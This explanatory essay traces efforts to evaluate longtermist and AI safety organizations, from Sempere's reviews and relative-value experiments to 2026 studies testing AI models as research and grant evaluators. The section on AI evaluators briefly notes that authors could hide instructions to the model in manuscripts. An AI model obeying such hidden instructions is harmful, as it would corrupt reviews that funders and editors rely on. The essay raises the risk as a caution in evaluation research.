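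In such a small field, most people who know enough to evaluate an organization will have worked with someone in it, so disclosure is a more realistic standard than complete independence. Aird met that standard in the comments, where he mentioned his jobs at two of the reviewed organizations and his role as a grantmaker.

### Why so few people copied the format

Money might have encouraged imitators. In the comments on the grantee review, the head of EA Funds welcomed outside scrutiny, and someone proposed paying $2,000 for any evaluation that received more than 120 karma, the forum's score based on readers' votes. The payment would not depend on the findings, so evaluators would have no reason to flatter the funder. The proposer admitted that people could game the scheme to some extent.

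By the totals on Sempere's sequence page, the grantee review (194 karma) and the twelve reviews (193) would have qualified, but the prize-post estimates (88) would not. Only one of two later reviews that Sempere wrote alone would have qualified. *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (2021), about the movement's online encyclopedia, got 78 karma and 18 comments. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022), about the spending of one of the movement's largest funders, got 308 karma and 97 comments. Readers may simply have cared more about a big funder than about an encyclopedia, and a bonus tied to karma would encourage evaluators to choose prominent targets even if others needed evaluating more.

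Larks's experience is another reason to doubt that karma would have been enough. In the discussion Eevee opened in 2023, he said his annual reviews got plenty of karma, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors had told him the reviews helped them, sometimes years later and usually without saying how much. He also learned, long afterward, that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had mentioned his work. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, offered to pay for new editions.

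People in the same discussion gave several reasons why there was no longtermist charity evaluator. Gooen pointed out that a few large funders supplied most of the money, whereas GiveWell serves many small donors. He also said that capable people preferred to work on the problems directly, and that the field was friendly enough that candid evaluation was scarce. A commenter, Jason, argued that evaluators do best with established charities that do much the same work for years and need more money than they can get. He thought that at least the top fifth of longtermist organizations would probably find funding anyway. But one reader said they had given nothing to longtermist causes partly because there was no evaluator. The lack of an evaluator may therefore be partly a cause of the shortage of small donors, as well as a result of it.

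CEvans made the more basic objection that longtermist work has no concrete feedback, so an evaluator can do little better than judge people's track records and reasoning. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, thought this much too strong. His team can test, for example, how much of a virus shows up in genetic sequencing data when a given share of people are infected. CEvans replied that using such results to estimate how much the work reduces catastrophic risk takes several more guesses, such as how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen. They can both be right, because an evaluator could compare two early-detection projects fairly well and still have no good way to compare either with a project on AI.

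Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought rough numbers were still better than "just trust us". To show what he meant, he estimated the value of a campaign for a law limiting the training of powerful AI systems. He gave the law a 4% chance of passing, and guessed that it would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point:

0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 "microdooms"

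A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Larsen then estimated a year of work by an average participant in a training program for alignment researchers. He assumed that 3,000 person-years of research had solved 1% of the alignment problem so far, and that solving all of it was half of what humanity needed:

0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 1.7 microdooms

On these figures, the campaign is worth about 240 times as much as the year of research. But Larsen called both estimates terrible and acknowledged that a badly written law could have an effect of −5 percentage points instead of +1. With that change, the campaign's estimated value falls from 400 microdooms to −2,000. He thought that about ten hours of work on each estimate could narrow the uncertainty considerably.

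CEvans doubted this and thought such totals would mislead donors who didn't know the field well. He preferred charities to publish their own calculations, so that informed readers could see the assumptions. ALLFED had already done so, and Sempere appreciated having a model that "gives something to disagree about". His exchange with ALLFED was the most precise argument in the comments on the twelve reviews, which suggests that a rough calculation can be useful even when its result is unreliable.

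Participants also disagreed about whether anyone would fund an evaluator. Joel Becker had taken early steps toward starting one and said that funders' lack of interest had blocked him. The next day Larsen wrote that he would love to fund one if he thought it would be done well. Staff at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, were already doing related work on climate change and nuclear risk, using methods somewhere between rules of thumb and GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models.

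### Reviews of AI safety organizations in 2025 and 2026

*Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. Michael Dickens replied that AI safety had no such evaluator. He also wrote that nobody had published even very rough estimates, but corrected himself after another user mentioned Sempere's 2021 work, which he called the only effort of the kind he knew of. Sempere's twelve reviews were a limited precedent, since they gave no cost-effectiveness figures and left out most alignment organizations.

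Austin thought that the people best placed to publish evaluations had little reason to. Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, could show their analyses to their own donors and would get funding either way, while publishing would only expose them to criticism. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy added that AI research changes so quickly that estimates go out of date, whereas GiveWell can rely on studies that took years. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested publishing separate estimates for different sets of basic assumptions, so that readers could use the estimate that matched their own.

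A few people attempted similar evaluations. *givewell for ai safety lessons learned in a week* describes about 20 hours spent exploring whether Manifund could play GiveWell's role, starting from organizations' theories of change. The post opens with an epistemic status, as Sempere's reviews do, and its author expected to write quite different things after 100 hours. In April 2026, Austin reported in Trazzi's thread that he and Marcus Abramovitch had published a cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety YouTubers. Manifund had no further analyses planned. Videos are easier to evaluate than most work because people can at least count views, as Sempere did for Robert Miles in 2021.

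Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* describes a different approach, in which the organization, which promotes effective donations, evaluates other evaluators and funds instead of individual charities. It plans to assess the new Transformative AI Fund once the fund has a record of grants, most likely in early 2027. Meanwhile, it counts as a good sign that managers of the Long-Term Future Fund passed on about $1 million that they could have granted themselves. This approach saves work but relies on insiders' trust, much as Sempere fell back on the Future of Humanity Institute's reputation.

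The method in *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) is the furthest from Sempere's. Its author works at FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, and used the tool to assess 18 AI safety funding proposals. For each, the tool estimated the probability of a single outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the requested amount or all of it. The outcomes were signs that influential outsiders were using the work, such as politicians signing a campaign statement. The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and contacted none of the applicants.

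The author ordered the results by the difference that full funding would make, and warned that this was not an order of merit. Four of the proposals show why, with the gain per $100,000 added here:

| Organization | Amount requested | Probability with nothing | Probability with full funding | Gain in percentage points | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
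| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 17 | 4.3 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |

ControlAI has the largest gain, but AI Safety Camp gains more than six times as much per dollar. The outcomes are too different for either column to show which is the better use of money. ControlAI needs 250 parliamentarians to support its campaign statements, while the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Sempere had also reviewed, needs two outside publications to build on its research. The author also cautions that the tool gives too little weight to warning signs that hardly affect the chosen outcome. Sempere's questions about leadership or possible harm could at least raise such problems.

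The forecasts have clear deadlines, so anyone can check in 2029 which outcomes happened. But each project will have received only one amount of money, so nobody will see what would have happened with a different amount. The gain from a donation, which is what donors most want to know, will remain an estimate.

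## Later experiments in estimating the value of projects

Readers of the twelve reviews couldn't tell how typical Sempere's judgment was. In 2022 he ran two experiments in which several people estimated the value of the same things. Both used relative value estimates, judgments of the form "A is worth ten times as much as B", which don't require a common unit like the QARP.

### Fifteen documents

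For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (March 2022), Sempere recruited Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen to compare 15 documents, from a forum comment on setting up a charity to Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Sempere's twelve organization reviews were also on the list. Each participant spent one to two hours, which averaged 24 to 48 minutes per document across all six participants.

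The participants used an app to compare two documents at a time, estimating how many times as valuable the first was as the second. Fifteen documents make 105 possible pairs, so the app reduced the number of comparisons with merge sort, a standard sorting method. It splits the list into small groups, orders each group, and then merges the groups by comparing the next document in one with the next in another. This skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier ones. Someone who had ranked A above B and B above C would not then be shown A and C, so they couldn't create a circle by ranking C above A. Leech finished the list in 36 comparisons.

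Merge sort keeps the order of the documents consistent, but not the ratios between their values. A user may compare two documents directly and later place others between them, which gives a second figure for the same ratio. Yagudin, for example, rated one document 33 times as valuable as another when he compared them directly, but his answers about the documents in between implied a ratio of 2 × 100 × 2, or 400.

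To combine such figures, Sempere fixed the value of one document, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, at 1. He then found every chain of comparisons that led steadily up or down from another document to this one, and multiplied the ratios along each chain. In his worked example, three chains connect B to the reference document A:

- B is worth 3 times X, X is worth 2 times Y, and Y is worth 10 times A, which makes 60.
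- B is worth 5 times N, and N is worth 4 times A, which makes 20.
- B is worth 25 times A in a direct comparison.

The estimate is the geometric mean of the three results:

(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

The geometric mean suits ratios because an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out. If answers differed by factors of hundreds, the highest would largely determine an ordinary average.

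The six participants mostly agreed on the order of the documents, but not on how much more valuable one was than another. Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so his top document was worth about 126,000 times as much as his bottom one. Leech's covered 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Leech defended a range of this size in the comments. He compared Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a stub article on the effective altruism wiki. The stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with an issue at least 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these gives a factor of 100 billion, assuming that value is proportional to readership, importance, and the number of new points. Another commenter, Hauke Hillebrandt, cited an essay arguing that many charities differ by a factor of at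 most 10 to 100.

Zhang doubted that he had useful intuitions. He thought that a few rare successes account for most of the impact of research, and that a work's impact depends on whether particular chains of events happened. For example, a report might have changed one funder's decision, or an early theory of information might have steered AI toward a more dangerous approach. Zhang said he had little sense of such effects unless he had thought deeply about a work, though he joked that this might be an excuse for his poor rankings. If he is right, averaging six people's estimates won't help much when none of them has looked into what a paper led to, because they will all be missing the same facts.

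Some participants also weren't sure whether "value" meant counterfactual value, Shapley value or total value, so some of the disagreement may have come from participants answering different questions.

### Moss's statistical model

Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalyzed the data with a model that treats each answer as the true ratio multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

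log(answer) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + σε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ measures how inconsistent a person's answers are. This is an ordinary linear regression, so it can use all of a person's comparisons at once, including those that Sempere's chains leave out.

For five of the six participants, σ was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of between two and three. Leech's σ was 2.22, a factor of about nine, although Sempere had called him generally consistent. A few extreme answers had raised Leech's σ, which fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four of them.

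Leech had tried hard to be consistent, which Moss advised against. If people adjust each answer to fit their earlier ones, the answers stop being independent measurements and the order of the questions can bias the result. Moss also saw no statistical reason to prevent circular rankings, and would even ask the same question twice, some time apart. The app's merge sort therefore prevents contradictions that would have helped show how noisy a person's judgments are.

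The level of agreement among the participants impressed Moss but disappointed Sempere. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the group scored 0.70, with pairs ranging from 0.40 for Leech and Moorhouse to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin. But the measure compares logarithms of values spread over many orders of magnitude, so two people can often differ by a factor of ten and still score well. That is enough agreement to tell a foundational paper from a forum comment, but not enough for a funder choosing between two similar papers. Even Moss's combined estimate put Shannon's paper anywhere from 44 to 10,740 times as valuable as the paper on Goodhart's law, and Moss suspected that the model still wasn't measuring the uncertainty correctly.

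### Nine AI safety grants

Leech had suggested that participants discuss their largest disagreements and then answer again, since one of them might know a fact the others had missed. Sempere included a discussion in his second experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (September 2022). It again had six participants, at least four of whom had taken part in the first experiment. They estimated the counterfactual value of nine grants, including $100,000 to the research group AI Impacts and $1,145,000 to the University of California, Berkeley.

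Each participant was supposed to use two methods. One was the app, which now accepted ranges such as "1 to 10". The other was a tree of comparisons, in which participants compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One participant guessed that such a year reduced existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by 0.03%.

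The two methods often gave ranges that didn't overlap, even when the same person estimated the value of the same grant. A participant might arrive at 10 to 100 with one method and 500 to 1,000 with the other. Each range was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, but when two ranges don't overlap, at least one must miss it. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow. This may be partly because he hadn't made clear whether they should cover a grant's actual value or only its expected value.

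About a month later, most of the participants discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 points among them. Their ranges now mostly overlapped. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, all six ranges overlapped. The narrowest was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. This overlap is weak evidence of agreement, because a range as wide as the second will overlap with almost anything. A reader also noticed that one participant gave another grant a range of 250 to 320 but a middle estimate of 35.

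Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy. The participants might have learned from one another, but they might also have given in to social pressure or deferred to whoever seemed to know most. They had also all received a briefing by Sempere that included some of his opinions. He wasn't very worried about its influence, because forecasters also start from outside figures such as base rates. Eli Lifland, who commented on a draft, found this unconvincing, since Sempere would naturally think his own opinions were accurate. Sempere suggested that a separate group could make its own estimates as a check.

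The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant by Sempere's calculation. He guessed that funders connected with effective altruism made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that evaluating them all this way would take between half and two full-time equivalents. That is little work for a whole field, and he hoped that practice could reduce the time to an hour per grant. But he had chosen participants who already knew something about the grants, because the research would otherwise have taken too long. In his 2021 review of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, he had found very little information about 6 of 23 grants. A panel evaluating hundreds of obscure grants would need many more hours or would have to guess. Lifland was more interested in thorough evaluations of whole organizations and research agendas.

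### The Centre for the Governance of AI

For important decisions, Sempere now preferred to estimate each step by which a project was supposed to do good. He tried this on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the group behind the Oxford research. His quick guesses were:

- a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, before 2030;
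- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain;
- a 90% chance that DeepMind is the company that does it;
- a 50% chance that it goes well, which GovAI raises to 55%.

Multiplying the first three chances by the improvement gives:

12% × 30% × 90% × 5 percentage points ≈ 0.16 percentage points

Sempere reported half of this, 0.081%. He seems to have also multiplied by the 50%, which is only the starting point for the improvement.

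He then replaced the single figures with ranges: 1 to 30%, 10 to 50%, 80 to 100%, and an improvement of 0.1 to 10 percentage points. He reported a result of 0.52%, about six times his first answer, and said a difference of that size was no surprise. He defined each range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail. Cut off at 100%, the four distributions have averages of about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 percentage points, whose product is 0.052%, not 0.52%, so he had probably misplaced a decimal point. The corrected estimate from the ranges is about a third of the corrected first answer.

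A few lines later, the 0.52% became 0.72%. Sempere used 0.72% to value GovAI's work at $7.2 billion to $72 billion, based on Zhang's suggestion that reducing existential risk by 0.01% was worth $100 million to $1 billion. With 0.052%, the range would be $520 million to $5.2 billion.

GovAI still looks like a bargain at that price, so the errors don't reverse Sempere's conclusion, which depends much more on his guess of 5 percentage points. He based that guess mainly on GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, having become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He called this method very crude and could imagine a figure below half a percentage point.

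Sempere argued that explicit estimates are easier to scrutinize. The GovAI case supports this, because anyone with his inputs can find the mistakes, whereas nobody can check a participant's feeling that the Oxford grant deserved 71 points out of 100. But readers have to redo the arithmetic to find them. Lifland quoted the first calculation, including the wrong total, but objected instead that it left out attracting and training people in AI governance, which he thought would be most of the good GovAI did. Sempere answered that the estimate was still meaningful. Lifland's objection is arguably more serious than the arithmetic errors, and the explicit steps let him see that one was missing.

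### Two contests

Sempere's institute also offered prizes for other people's estimates. One contest asked for the value of the top ten career paths recommended by 80,000 Hours, the career advice organization he had reviewed. Few people entered, and none produced a complete estimate. The judges found the methods ingenious but thought they needed much more work before anyone could base a decision on them. Sempere concluded that the institute had underestimated how hard the task was.

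One entrant used an economic model to compare recruiting more people to effective altruism with working directly on existential risk, and concluded "with 99.7% confidence" that recruiting did more good. Sempere pointed out that this was only the probability within the model. If the conclusion was wrong, the most likely reason was that the model was wrong, and the 99.7% figure didn't include that possibility.

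Relative values did have one practical use here, which was dividing the prize money. Each of the three judges estimated how valuable the entries were compared with one another, and the average of their estimates determined each entrant's share.

The other contest was for uses of Squiggle, the institute's programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. Erich Grunewald used it to predict how many billionaires would belong to the effective altruism movement in five years. His model gave a 5 to 10% chance that the number would fall over that period. Soon after the judging, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and at least two of the movement's billionaires, including the major donor Sam Bankman-Fried, lost their fortunes.

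Sempere wrote that people might have made better decisions about budgets and careers if they had considered this estimate. As far as he could tell, they had read it on the forum and forgotten it. Grunewald was more modest about the forecast. He had mostly assumed that effective altruists' unusually high rate of billionaires would fall toward that of Ivy League graduates, and he hadn't considered that several fortunes could disappear at once. One event can't show whether 5 to 10% was the right figure, but the estimate took little effort and identified a real risk.

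### AI systems as evaluators

Sempere had hoped to use the first experiment to build a shared unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how a trusted group would rate a new project, and a funder could pay for it accordingly. The inconsistent answers made him doubt that the group's opinion was good enough to use as the target for forecasts. But he guessed that funders were just as inconsistent, which was one reason he was excited about "augmenting or partially automating them".

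AI models can now write evaluations of research for a few dollars per paper. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro with experts paid by The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research in economics and social science. The model rated 45 papers using the experts' instructions. On overall quality, it agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order. The model's correlation with an expert was 0.44, after an adjustment for comparing it with an average of several experts.

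It also gave higher ratings than the experts, averaging 81 out of 100 against their 74, and tended to pull very high and very low ratings toward the middle. Pulling ratings toward the middle would be a serious flaw in choosing grants if most of the value comes from a few exceptional projects. On some papers it missed problems that the experts considered important. Klotzbücher and colleagues also warn that authors could hide instructions to the model in their manuscripts. They recommend using such models to supplement human reviewers, not to replace them.

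The experts agreed least on some of the questions closest to Sempere's, so an AI model that imitates experts on those questions is copying judgments that vary widely from one expert to another. The correlation between experts' answers was 0.40 on whether the evidence supported a paper's claims, 0.18 on how much the paper advanced knowledge, and 0.13 on its global relevance.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on judging proposals for AI safety research, a task closer to grantmaking. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four people scored each proposal, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores. This made it possible to compare each person's judgments with those of people outside their discussion, much like the independent check Sempere had suggested.

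Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, people in different pairs agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% only when the researchers reported strong confidence in their judgments. People who reach a consensus in one discussion may therefore be no closer to what another group would conclude, which is discouraging for Sempere's second experiment.

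For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had clearly preferred one. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others did little better than chance. Some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so it is hard to say which model judges best. Baig and colleagues think that future models could match the researchers.

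In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the AI models couldn't search the web, so neither could form a considered opinion. Zhang made a similar complaint about the 2022 comparisons. These limits may mean that the test underestimates what both could do with more time.

The wording of the prompt can strongly affect how a model judges proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, recognized 5% of the weak research proposals with a standard prompt and 56% with a more aggressive one. But the aggressive prompt also reduced the share of sound proposals it recognized from 100% to 74%. A funder using such a model would have to decide how harsh to make it, which could change which projects got money.

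AI models do much better when experiments can show whether they were right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models fixed problems in AI research and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate AI agent programmed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' score with less than half as much computing for its experiments. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *rTaste* (2026) found a similar gap, with AI systems better at proposing small experiments than at judging their own proposals.
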